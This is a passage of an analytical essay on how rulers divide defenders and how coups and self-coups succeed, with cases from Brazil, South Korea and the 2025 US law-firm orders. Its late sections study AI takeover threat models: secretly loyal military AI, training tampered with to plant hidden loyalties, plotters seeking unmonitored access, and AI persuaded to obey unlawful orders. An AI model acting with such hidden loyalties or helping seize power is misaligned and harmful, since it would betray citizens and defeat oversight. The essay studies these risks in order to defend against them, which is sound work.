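So nobody should apply the percentages to a real crisis. The direction of the effects is more reliable, because the experimenters changed one condition at a time and paid people for their choices. The effects also held when a small team made each decision. Cason and Mui found that teams committed violations at the same rate as individuals, and that communication could help deter team rulers too. This has some relevance to courts and cabinets, which decide as groups, though a team of students is very different from a general staff.

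### Buying a few defenders cheaply

With more than two defenders, the ruler has to decide whom to pay and how much. Economists studied this problem in the contracts a monopolist uses to keep out competitors. In 1991 Eric Rasmusen, J. Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley asked in *Naked Exclusion* why customers would sign a contract that forbids them to buy from a cheaper rival. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston revised their answer in 2000.

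Suppose a monopolist has three customers, and a rival will enter the market only if at least two of them are free to buy from it. Competition would save each customer $10. Keeping the rival out is worth $8 per customer to the monopolist, or $24 in all. Compensating all three customers would cost $30, which is more than the monopolist would gain. But it needs only two of them to sign exclusive contracts, which would cost $20. The third customer gets nothing and still pays the high price.

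In the original argument, customers might even sign for free if each expected the other two to sign and concluded that refusing was pointless. Customers could escape this trap, described in the last section, by becoming more optimistic that the others would refuse. Segal and Whinston showed that a monopolist who can make different offers to different customers doesn't need them to be pessimistic.

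The monopolist can exclude the rival even more cheaply by approaching the customers one after another. The first customer knows that if it refuses, the monopolist can still profitably buy the other two for $20. The rival will stay out either way, so the first customer may as well sign for a dollar. The monopolist then needs only one more signature, and the second customer knows that the third would sell for $10, so it also signs for a dollar. The monopolist has paid $2 for exclusion that would have cost $20 if both customers had held out for their full losses.

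A plotter could use the same sequence on party leaders or regional commanders. Each one sells cheaply because the next one is for sale.

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) finds a more extreme result for a committee that decides by majority. If five legislators are voting on a decree that would do each of them $10,000 of harm, a plotter could offer each one $11,000 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive and $10 for any other yes vote.

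A legislator's vote is decisive if exactly two of the other four vote yes. Voting yes then earns the legislator $11,000 but causes the $10,000 loss, a net gain of $1,000, while voting no earns nothing. In every other case the vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting yes earns $10. Voting yes is therefore better whatever the others do. All five vote yes, so nobody's vote is decisive, and the plotter pays $50 in total to impose $50,000 of harm.

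This is troubling because it works even on people who understand it completely. Each legislator can see that all five will lose, but each still does better by voting yes.

In practice the scheme has weak points. The plotter must be able to see how each person voted, so a secret ballot defeats it. The legislators must believe that the plotter would pay $33,000 if exactly three of them voted yes, though no court would enforce such a contract. And a legislator who would give up more than $10 to avoid the shame of a yes vote would need a larger payment. Few real offers are likely to be this precise, but it is easy to imagine a leader promising to be very grateful to whoever provides the last vote.

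Targets of divide-and-conquer tactics sometimes respond by uniting. Cason and Mui mention U.S. airlines that used the bankruptcy courts to impose concessions on particular unions. Some of the unions then joined forces across companies and occupations as Airline Workers United.

### The executive orders against law firms

A recent American dispute resembles these models in several ways, although people disagree about whether it belongs with them. Early in his second term, President Donald Trump signed executive orders against large law firms associated with his political rivals. The orders sought to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cancel government contracts, according to *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case summary by the pro-democracy legal organisation States United. They also required government contractors to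 disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. This put pressure on the firms' clients, who could avoid trouble by moving to a competitor.

Nine law firms made deals with the administration in March and April 2025, promising a total of $940 million of free legal work for causes that the president supported. Paul Weiss settled first, promising $40 million after the president signed an order against it. The other eight settled before he had signed any order against them, for $100 million or $125 million each. The amounts rose as more firms settled, which fits the idea that each deal weakens the firms that haven't yet made one, though the later firms may also just have been richer or more frightened.

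Four firms sued: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Each won in district court in May or June 2025, before judges appointed by presidents of both parties. The government appealed. On March 2, 2026 it told the appeals court that it would drop the cases, but it reversed that decision a day later. By March 6 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026) was defending all four orders. A three-judge panel heard arguments on May 14, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that a decision was expected within weeks. A lawyer quoted in the article thought the government's best hope was to save the part of the orders that revoked security clearances.

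The administration's orders accused the firms of partisan and dishonest litigation, of damaging national security or elections, and of racial discrimination through their diversity programmes. In the appeal, the administration relied heavily on the president's authority over security clearances. Its lawyer argued that courts could not review a decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason, even if it was a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). Conservative groups supporting the orders told the court that Perkins Coie had "unclean hands" because of its part in what they called the "Russiagate hoax", according to Law360's *Jenner & Block LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026).

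One could reasonably argue that none of this belongs in a discussion of plots. Trump held office lawfully, signed the orders in public and defended them in court. Presidents of both parties lose constitutional cases, and losing one is not an attempt to seize power. Law firms may also decline cases or make deals for ordinary commercial reasons.

The firms disagreed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) quotes a brief in which WilmerHale's lawyers wrote that the attacks "pose a severe threat to the legal profession and the rule of law". Courts can act only on the cases that somebody brings, so a government that frightens lawyers away from suing it weakens the courts even if it leaves judges alone. The orders are a clear example of selective pressure on people who might oppose a government, but they don't establish that anyone planned to overthrow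 the constitution.

The case only partly fits the two-group game. B is rewarded for standing aside, whereas a firm that settled gave something up to be left alone. A better match for B is a competitor that was never a target and stood to gain clients. Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues in March 2025 that instead of supporting the firm, some rivals had been soliciting its clients and trying to recruit its lawyers.

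A more important difference is that a challenge in the game succeeds only if both groups join it, whereas a single firm could sue and win before an independent judge. As long as courts work and the government obeys them, divide and conquer is a much weaker tactic than in the model, because it has to work on everyone who might sue.

Even so, winning in court didn't undo the whole effect. Masnick (2026), in *paul weiss*, a page of posts on the blog Techdirt, cites legal writer David Lat's reporting that large firms are mostly missing from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. Masnick harshly criticizes the firms that settled, but also reports Lat's view that things hadn't turned out too badly for them. If Lat is right, giving in was tolerable for each firm and mostly hurt people who wanted a large firm to represent them.

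Others have taken over some of the work. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small firms handle an outsize share of the cases against the administration because they are less afraid of retribution. They presumably have fewer clients who depend on federal contracts. The American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, has also challenged the orders, represented by Susman Godfrey. Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case* reports that the Justice Department has asked the judge to disqualify the firm, arguing that its lawyers might have to be witnesses. When an association sues, no individual member has to step forward and become the next target, which makes the suit a little like the reshuffled labels in the laboratory.

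### What equal advice adds

Divide and conquer takes a lot of staff work. Someone has to find out what each defender wants and fears, decide whom to leave alone, and draft a different offer for each. AI advisers can do much of this, and a ruler can use the results immediately.

Suppose that six of ten defenders must act together to stop a plot, so the plotters have to keep five of them out. Keeping out the cheapest defender costs 1, the next costs 2, and so on up to 10. Plotters who can't tell the defenders apart have to offer everyone 5, and the five who accept cost them 25 in total. Plotters who know each defender's price can pay 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15, which is 40% less.

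Each defender has an equally good adviser, but that adviser may well recommend taking the offer. In the last section, private advisers recommended surrender because they correctly expected others to surrender. Here B's adviser would recommend it even if A were certain to fight, because 9 is more than 7. Legal advice has similar limits. A good AI lawyer might have told Paul Weiss in March 2025 that it would probably win in court, but Karp told colleagues that winning wouldn't have solved the problem, because clients would still have seen the firm as unwelcome in Washington.

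An adviser can help B more by looking further ahead. B loses 2 today by joining a successful challenge, but would lose 6 by becoming the next victim. If B weighs the next round equally with this one, it gains by joining if doing so lowers its chance of being next by more than one third. People in a ruler's favour probably tend to underestimate that chance, and an adviser that has studied what happened to earlier favourites could correct them. That correction may be the most valuable help private advice offers defenders against this tactic. But the ruler's adviser can recommend treating loyal favourites well and punishing the first one who helps a victim, which makes resistance look more dangerous than loyalty.

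AI could also help defenders find each other and make their case well. The jump from 15% to 58% suggests that better conversation can help a lot, but I would not assume that AI-written messages have the same effect.

A favoured responder's message shows, among other things, that a person bothered to write it, so a victim who suspects that an adviser drafted it to persuade as many people as possible may trust it less.

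Dal Bó's example of five legislators shows how far private advice can fall short. An adviser to all five would tell them to vote no together. But if each legislator asks a personal adviser which vote leaves that legislator better off, all five advisers will correctly answer yes.

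## How united the plotters are

The ruler in these games is a single player who decides to violate someone's rights and then does it. Real plotters need other people to sign orders, guard buildings, detain opponents and keep quiet beforehand. Each of those people has a career to lose and a private opinion about whether the plan will work, so a plot can fail for many of the same reasons as the resistance to it.

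### Soldiers who want to be on the winning side

Singh, who teaches at the U.S. Naval War College, studied coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and looked closely at seven in Ghana. He argued that soldiers do what they expect other soldiers to do, which explains both how a small group can bluff its way into power and why so many groups fail. According to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he rejected the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger force wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

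Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They had thought about their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and both were reasons to join the likely winner. In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says some officers say they backed the side that was starting to win, though they preferred the other, because they feared starting a civil war like the one an unresolved coup started in Spain.

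*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) gives a formula for this choice. If a coup succeeds with probability *P*, joining it is worth *P* × *b* − (1 − *P*) × *k*, where *b* is the benefit of joining a coup that succeeds and *k* is the loss from joining one that fails. Suppose an officer would gain 2 from a promotion if the coup succeeded and lose 6 from a prison term if it failed. Joining then makes sense only if *P* is above 6/8, or 75%. As with the defenders, *P* depends on how many others join.

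The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how this can defeat a group that starts out much stronger. On Singh's account, the plotters had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to believe their soldiers would disobey, so they cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment and soon gave up.

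Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, the conspirators told other officers that the whole army had joined them. This claim influenced many officers while Hitler's fate was uncertain, but it lost credibility once they learned he was alive. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt in Tokyo until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. In 2016, Turkish plotters seized a television station and announced their victory, as Singh's theory would recommend, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a similar objection about one of Singh's own cases, in which mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

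These cases are consistent with the idea that soldiers act on their expectations, but they suggest that plotters can't make soldiers expect whatever they like. An announcement that the army has changed sides is believable only if the army could plausibly have done so. Such an announcement usually isn't believable in established democracies because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

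### Secrecy and numbers

One way to raise *P* is to recruit more people beforehand, but any recruit might leak the plot. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking it each month, independently of the others. The chance that a plot of 30 people stays secret for six months is then 0.98^180, or about 3%. For a plot of five, it is 0.98^30, or about 55%.

In this calculation, time matters as much as the number of people. Thirty people who need one month have the same 55% chance as five people who need six. Plotters can therefore recruit most people at the last minute, but then they won't know whether those people will cooperate. According to Asia Times, South Korea's Yoon apparently acted without the prior support of his own party's leaders, who then voted against him.

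The 2% is only an illustration, and real leaks are unlikely to be independent. A member who thinks the plot is failing has a strong reason to inform on it before somebody else does, so one piece of bad news could prompt several people to talk. Asking someone to join is also dangerous, because the person may refuse and report the request. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 281 coup conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026, alongside 880 coups that plotters attempted. There must have been other conspiracies that nobody discovered.

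Removing checks gradually avoids much of this problem. A leader appoints loyal judges in public, and the people who help may not think of themselves as plotters.

### Why followers doubt a leader's promises

Plotters can also try to raise *b* by promising rewards, but Myerson explains why followers may not believe these promises. A leader needs supporters to win but may be able to manage without them afterward, and no court will enforce a contract to overthrow the government.

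In Myerson's model, a leader pays a group of captains an income for as long as he stays in power, and they fight for him whenever a challenger appears. The smallest income for which a captain will fight is *c*(δ + λ)/*p*, where *c* is the cost of fighting, δ is now the yearly rate at which captains discount the future, λ is the average number of challengers a year and *p* is the leader's chance of winning. Suppose fighting costs a captain the equivalent of five years' salary, the discount rate is 5%, and a challenger appears every five years on average. A captain then needs 2.5 times a normal salary if the leader has an even chance of winning, but only about 1.7 times if the leader has a three-in-four chance. Having more captains makes the leader more likely to win, so he can pay each of them less.

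But each captain has to believe that the others are really there. Myerson calls a leader absolute if he deals with each captain separately and the captains don't communicate with each other. Such a leader can cheat one captain without the rest finding out. The captains know this, so they doubt that he will keep as many of them as he says. Myerson proves that an absolute leader would always be better off with more captains than he can credibly promise to keep.

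A leader whose promises aren't believed can hold a court in the old sense, a place where supporters regularly meet. There they can complain to each other and notice if somebody stops turning up. The leader's promises become believable if cheating one supporter means losing the trust of all of them.

This remedy is awkward for people who need secrecy. Keeping supporters apart limits what any one of them can reveal but makes the leader's promises hard to believe. Bringing them together builds trust, but then each can betray all the others, and together they could get rid of the leader. Most governments can gather their supporters openly, which may be one reason it is easier to plot from inside the presidential palace.

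In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin present a model in which a competent deputy is better at judging whether a rival is strong enough to win, and therefore when betrayal would be worthwhile. Vulnerable rulers therefore tend to choose mediocre deputies and accept worse work. Plotters who have not yet won are even more vulnerable, so they have good reason to prefer loyalty to talent.

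### Officials who receive an unlawful order

Many of the people a president needs for a self-coup never join a plot. They find out about it when an order arrives, and then decide how hard to work at carrying the order out. Dragu and Polborn model this decision in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*.

A ruler chooses a policy, which may be illegal, and many officials each choose how much effort to put into carrying it out. If the ruler later loses power, officials who carried out illegal orders may face prosecution or dismissal, with worse penalties for those who did more. But the harder the officials work, the less likely the ruler is to lose power. Working hard therefore seems fairly safe to an official who expects colleagues to do the same, but much riskier to one who expects them to do little.

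In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into a legal order. An illegal order can lead to either of two stable outcomes.

| What officials expect of their colleagues | Effort on an illegal order | Chance of later punishment | How far beyond the law the ruler must want to go before breaking it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work | 1.88 | 3% | 0.12 |
| Foot-dragging | 0.59 | 84% | 1.41 |

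The officials and penalties are the same in both rows. If officials expect each other to work hard, the fear of punishment restrains only a ruler who wants to go slightly beyond the law. If they expect each other to drag their feet, even a ruler who wants to go more than ten times as far beyond it does better with a legal policy that officials carry out properly. About nine tenths of the restraint in the second case comes from what officials expect of each other.

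A clear, widely known law can produce that expectation, as a constitutional limit can for Weingast's two groups. Soldiers who all know that summary killings are illegal have an obvious occasion to hold back together. The law must still carry some prospect of punishment, because otherwise a selfish official has no reason to hold back. Punishment can take a long time. Greece began prosecuting members of its military and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, but courts in Argentina and Chile began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after military rule ended.

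Officials may also tolerate more than the law allows. In another version of the example, the legal limit is 1.8 and the ruler would like a policy of 3. Officials work hard on anything up to 2 and deliberately work slowly on anything beyond that. The ruler then chooses 2, which is illegal but much closer to the legal limit than 3. If officials gradually get used to each small violation, the limit they enforce could keep rising.

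### How often coups and self-coups succeed

About half of ordinary coup attempts succeed. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 477 attempts by military officers between 1950 and 2017, of which 229, or 48%, succeeded. In the five other datasets it compares, between 40% and 51% of attempts succeeded. In the Cline Center's current list, 472 of the 880 attempts succeeded, or 54%, but adding the 281 conspiracies as failures lowers the rate to 41%.

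Definitions account for some of the differences. Powell and Thyne call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, while Albrecht and colleagues require ten days and leave out attempts led by civilians. Both count only attempts to unseat the sitting executive, which excludes self-coups.

In their Asia Times primer, political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, so autocracies alone can't explain the high success rate of self-coups. They include only concrete, illegal actions, which excludes cases like Bolivia in 2017, where the courts approved President Evo Morales's bid to escape term limits. At most nine of the attempts failed, which is too few to put much weight on the exact rate.

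Presidents may succeed more often than colonels because they already command the people they need, and officials are used to obeying them. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues instead that success rates mainly reflect the risks plotters are willing to take, because plotters wait until the odds justify an attempt. Under the formula for joining a coup, plotters who would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure act once *P* reaches 50%. Presidents already have an office to lose and less left to gain. If they would lose four times as much from failure as they would gain from success, they wait until *P* reaches 80%. Colonels could then succeed about 50% of the time and presidents about 80%, even if presidents were no better at seizing power.

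Presidents do have reason to fear failure. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup. Still, I doubt that caution explains the whole difference, because cautious leaders who rarely got good odds would rarely try, and self-coups have become more common.

Albrecht and colleagues also found that coups led from the top of the military are much more likely to succeed than those led from the lower and middle ranks. Orbach reports that Singh attributes this to senior generals having the influence and connections to convince others that the matter has already been decided. But generals have more to lose than captains, so they may also be choosier about when to try.

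These rates are weak evidence about ordinary coups in established democracies. Timoneda notes that nearly three quarters of coup attempts take place in dictatorships. Chin and Wright say that most self-coup failures happen when military and party elites defect.

### Brazil's commanders in 2022

President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Brazil's federal police later accused Bolsonaro and 36 associates of plotting to stay in power (The Portugal News, 2025). In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Federal Court voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of attempting a coup, with Judge Luiz Fux voting to acquit. Bolsonaro denied the charge and said he had only discussed constitutional options.

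The majority found that Bolsonaro had sought the armed forces' support for a decree to prevent the transfer of power. The army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, testified that they had refused to take part. Baptista Júnior said the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had put his forces at the president's disposal. Garnier denied this, but the court convicted him too.

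Baptista Júnior also testified that Freire Gomes had told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes remembered a milder warning about the legal consequences. Either way, Bolsonaro learned that the army, the largest of the three services, wouldn't help, and the navy could hardly have taken control of Brazil without it.

The group also had trouble with its own members. Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid made a plea agreement and gave evidence against the others. Walter Braga Netto, a former defence minister whom the court also convicted, had sent messages urging an ally to attack Baptista Júnior, the air force commander, as a traitor and to praise Garnier. This apparent attempt to divide and conquer came after Baptista Júnior had refused, and it didn't change his mind.

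The case is less encouraging about active resistance. Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior refused to help, but neither told the public at the time what the president had proposed. Refusing in private was probably much safer than publicly accusing a sitting president. It was enough because the plan needed their cooperation, but a plan that only needed them to stay out of the way might have succeeded.

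### Better advice for people who still need accomplices

An AI adviser can do much of a plot's planning and paperwork, so the plot needs fewer people and less time. If the plot of 30 could manage with 20 members and three months of preparation, its chance of staying secret would rise from 3% to about 30%, entirely because it needs less human work.

But under symmetric access, each of the 20 has an adviser too. A nervous member can ask how likely the plot is to succeed, what the penalty for failure is, and what prosecutors offer the first person to come forward. If such advice raises the monthly chance of a leak from 2% to 4%, the plot's chance of staying secret falls back to about 9%.

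Equal advice also worsens the problem Egorov and Sonin describe. A leader who chose a mediocre but loyal deputy can now get competent work from that deputy, because the AI does the difficult parts. But the deputy can use the same AI to work out when changing sides would be advantageous. The leader might forbid the deputy to use an independent adviser, but the ban would be hard to enforce and would do little to build trust.

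Plotters with AI advice still need soldiers, police and officials to carry out the plan. The advice may help a leader persuade them or choose a better moment, but they can still refuse. If AI only gave advice, plotters would still have most of their internal problems.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Automation would be a more serious change. Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that sufficiently capable AI systems that obey one person could replace them all. If AI systems took over 25 of the roles in the plot of 30, only five people would remain, and the plot's chance of lasting six months would rise from 3% to 55%. The 25 people replaced would also no longer be there to refuse at the decisive moment.

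Ordinary people would lose influence for the same reason. In the interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country couldn't function without people's cooperation. A government that could automate enough of the work would have less reason to give in to a strike.

Plotters may not have to replace everyone. Dragu and Polborn didn't consider machines, but their numerical example can easily include them. Suppose AI systems do a fixed share of the work and put the full effort of 2 into every order, legal or not. Once their share exceeds one ninth, the outcome in which the human officials hold back disappears. The machines make the ruler so secure that officials who expect their colleagues to hold back would still want to work a little harder than they do, and this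 continues until everybody is working hard.

If the AI systems instead refuse all illegal orders, a share of only about one twentieth is enough to remove the outcome in which officials work hard. These fractions depend on numbers that Dragu and Polborn chose for illustration, so they are not reliable thresholds for a real ministry. But they suggest that the first AI systems in a government could have a large effect on the people around them, and that it matters a great deal whether those systems obey illegal orders.

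Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. But an unlawful order can be hard to recognise, because a head of state has real legal authority and, in a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what the law requires. Leaders could also use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to cooperate. Some people inside AI companies can use versions with few safeguards, so a refusal by the public version wouldn't stop them.

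Refusing to take part may not be enough to stop a coup, either. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% responded to the crisis by doing nothing. Inaction hurts the ruler in Dragu and Polborn's model because he needs officials to do the work, but it helps the plotters in Davidson's example because the 10% can do the work themselves. A military system that reliably stays out of politics would therefore be a good safeguard against the plan in Brazil but a poor one against the coup Davidson describes.

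Usage records are another risk for plotters. Investigators could use a log of requests to an AI system to see who asked for what and when, whereas a human accomplice may forget a conversation or deny it. The log would deter plotters only if someone outside the group kept it and could read it. Davidson and colleagues worry that company executives could demand unmonitored access, perhaps by saying that it would make them more productive or reduce legal risks. Heads of state could make similar demands on national security grounds.

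Plotters also have to wonder whom the AI serves. Davidson and colleagues describe secret loyalties, where a system appears to serve its users but serves whoever tampered with its training. They mainly worry that such a system could help a coup, but it could also mislead a plotter who relied on it. A president who replaces generals with a private company's AI has to trust the company instead. The company's chief executive might have less to worry about as a plotter, at least if nobody else could have altered the training.

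Automation also makes the leader's promises to human supporters less believable. In Myerson's model, captains can hold a leader to a promise because he will need them again. A general who helps install an army of obedient machines helps remove that need, and Davidson and colleagues say that a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters. A general who understands this should demand his reward in advance or refuse to help.

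That gives defenders an opportunity while automation is still incomplete. People have to buy the systems, test them and decide whose orders the systems will follow, and many of those people would lose influence if the systems obeyed a single leader. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and that nobody be allowed to direct enough of it to stage a coup. These rules are much easier to adopt while the leader still needs the generals.

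## What each defender is allowed to do, and how fast

Rules about military AI have to be in place before a crisis, because once a self-coup begins, each defender has only the legal powers it already holds. Some of these powers work much faster than others. A party leader can call members to parliament within minutes, while a constitutional court may take months to remove a president.

The details differ from country to country, but in most constitutional democracies the defenders' positions look roughly like this.

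| Defender | What lets it act | Fastest lawful move | Whom it may confer with | What depends on others' obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | A case that somebody brings | A temporary order, within hours or days | Other judges, and both sides of the case together | Officials and police must carry out the order |
| Legislature | Enough members in session | A vote against the measures, within hours | Almost anyone | The executive must comply with the vote |
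| Parties | A decision by their leaders | Calling members to parliament, within minutes | Almost anyone | Members must follow their leaders |
| Civil service | An order or duty that falls to the official | Refusing an unlawful order, at once | Superiors, government lawyers and official watchdogs | Colleagues must not do the work instead |
| Armed forces | An order through the chain of command | Refusing an unlawful order, at once | Superiors and military lawyers | Other units must also hold back |
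| Press | Facts worth publishing | Publishing them, within minutes | Sources and, more cautiously, other newsrooms | Broadcasters and networks must keep running |
| Civil society | People willing to take part | A statement or a demonstration, within an hour or so | Almost anyone | Police must let people gather |

Courts have the least freedom to act on their own initiative, because they have to wait for someone to bring a case. In an urgent case, a court can issue a temporary order the same day, but the officials who must carry it out may work for the leader it restrains.

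A legislature can usually act without waiting for a case, but the number of members it needs depends on how the emergency law works. Suppose a chamber has 100 members. If an emergency lasts until the chamber passes a law to end it, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the members, opponents need 67 votes to overcome a veto. If the emergency instead expires after 30 days unless 51 members vote to renew it, 50 members can end it by not voting. The president then has to assemble a majority to keep the emergency in force. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on AI and presidential power, suggests such a limit for the United States, which has more than 40 national emergencies in force, but adds that a president could veto the law creating it.

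Parties and civil society groups have little formal power, but they can talk to almost anybody, so they are the most likely to bring the other defenders together. Civil servants and soldiers mainly have the power to refuse. LawAI's research agenda *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* says that American law protects civil servants from punishment at work for refusing to break the law. Civil servants and soldiers can also reveal an order to the press or a watchdog, as people inside the government did with the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. One person's refusal takes effect immediately but may achieve little, since the leader can give the same order to somebody else.

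The press can't compel anyone to do anything, but unlike a private adviser, it can tell everybody the same thing at the same time.

### Why judges, officials and editors keep their distance

The limits on who may confer with whom slow the defenders down, but they protect things that a defence of the constitution needs.

Judges generally may not discuss a pending case with one side while the other is absent. If a chief justice helped opposition leaders write their complaint against a president, the court would later rule on its own work, and the president's supporters would have good reason to reject the result. South Korea was bitterly divided when its Constitutional Court considered removing President Yoon. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) reports that his supporters had already stormed another courthouse after a ruling against him. *South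 Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, by the judge Eungi Hong, describes how the Constitutional Court answered seven procedural objections from Yoon one by one. If the court had met privately with his opponents, he would have had a much stronger objection. The court removed him in April 2025, and the presidential office took down its flag 20 minutes later.

Officials have to treat citizens alike whatever party those citizens support. When a tax inspector takes advice from the opposition, it is hard to tell whether the reason is good or bad. This concern is greater with soldiers, because generals who are allowed to plan with politicians to restrain a president can also plan to replace one. Article 5 of South Korea's constitution requires the armed forces to stay politically neutral (Korea Legislation Research Institute, *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*).

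Editors have a more practical reason. A newspaper that plans its coverage with the opposition will probably lose the trust of the president's supporters, the readers whose minds it would most need to change.

AI advisers don't remove these limits. A judge who isn't allowed to phone the opposition's lawyers isn't allowed to have an AI system negotiate with the lawyers' AI system either. But defenders can still respond to each other's public acts without planning together. A general can read a court's ruling, and a court can take account of a vote in parliament. Lawful cooperation between defenders therefore mostly has to happen in public and in the right order, which takes time.

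### South Korea, 3 and 4 December 2024

President Yoon declared martial law on live television at 10:29 p.m., according to an Associated Press timeline in Newsday. Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* puts the declaration six minutes earlier. At 10:40 the main opposition party called for an emergency session of the National Assembly. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, headed there too and joined the call to annul the declaration.

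Martial law took effect at 11 p.m., as crowds and riot police gathered outside the Assembly. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there, asked the public to come and help members get inside, and climbed a fence to get in. At 11:28 the military announced media controls and a suspension of political activity but took no immediate steps to enforce them. By around midnight more than 150 members had arrived, though many struggled to get past soldiers and police to the chamber.

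The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, who had also climbed a fence, opened the session at 12:35 a.m. At 1:02 members voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, and the security forces began leaving within minutes. Yoon announced at 4:20 that he had ordered the troops to withdraw, and martial law formally ended at 4:30 after a cabinet meeting.

The constitution made this fast response possible. Under Article 77, the president must lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members asks for it (Library of Congress, 2024). The Assembly has 300 members, so 151 votes were enough, and opposition parties already held a majority. Members didn't need approval from a judge, a second chamber or the president to vote. They knew the rule, and as they reached the building, they could see how many others had come.

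Even so, the motion would have failed if soldiers had kept 40 of the 190 members out. According to the Constitutional Court's judgment, in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), Yoon told commanders to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members had assembled. He also called the national police chief six times. Police blocked the entrances, and some members never got in. The court concluded that the quick vote was possible only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

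Ending martial law also required Yoon to comply with the vote. The Supreme Court had previously taken the position that martial law continues until the president lifts it, whatever the Assembly demands, according to The Asia Business Daily. So martial law remained legally in force for almost three and a half hours after the vote, even though the legislature had done everything it could. If Yoon had refused to lift it, the outcome would have depended on whether soldiers followed the Assembly's vote or the president's orders.

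Better legal advice could have saved the members little time. They voted 153 minutes after the declaration. The first 126 minutes passed before the Speaker opened the session, while members travelled to the building and tried to get in. An AI system that made the parliamentary business instantaneous would have saved at most the remaining 27 minutes. Lawyers outside parliament were also quick, and the bar association cited the same article of the constitution in an urgent statement, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Bar Association and Minbyeon Issue Urgent Statement on Martial Law*.

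Removing Yoon took far longer than stopping him. Impeaching a president requires two thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes, so the 190 members who had voted together that night were ten short. The first impeachment motion failed to come to a vote, and the Assembly passed a second on 14 December. That suspended Yoon from his duties at once, which gave the Constitutional Court time to hear the case properly. It questioned 16 witnesses over 11 hearings and ruled after 111 days. The court would have been too slow to stop the troops at the Assembly, but the delay did less damage because the legislature had already taken the urgent steps.

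The criminal cases are still going on two years later. In February 2026 a Seoul district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he deployed troops to try to paralyse parliament and arrest important politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Yoon maintains that he meant only to warn an opposition-controlled parliament. Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and its ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

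The first final verdict came in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon. The case covered his violation of cabinet members' right to deliberate, a falsified proclamation, and his use of presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Associated Press, 2026). On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced another of his sentences from 30 years to 23. In that case, Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law, as The Korea Times reported in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The former defence minister also received 23 years. These verdicts came too late to help the assembly members climbing fences in 2024, but they give the next group of officials a reason to stall.

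### Tunisia from July 2021

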